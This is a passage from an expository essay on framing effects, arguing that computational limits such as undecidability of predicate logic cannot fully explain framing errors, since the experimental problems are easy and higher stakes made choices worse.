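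No known method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the descriptions. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Predicate logic, the language of Gold and List's model, adds words like "every" and "some". In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no procedure can decide every case in predicate logic, however long it runs. Any real agent will therefore miss some equivalences, as Lipman's impossible worlds allow, and may not be to blame for treating those descriptions differently.

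But these limits concern the hardest cases, and the problems psychologists use to study framing are much easier. Checking the disease problem takes one subtraction, and merging two of Birnbaum's branches takes one addition. Tversky and Kahneman allow that the effort of looking for other frames can sometimes justify using the first one that comes to mind. If saving effort were the whole explanation, people should take more care when more is at stake, but in Rabin and Weizsäcker's laboratory, multiplying the imaginary stakes by a hundred raised the share who chose the worse combination from 34% to 54%.
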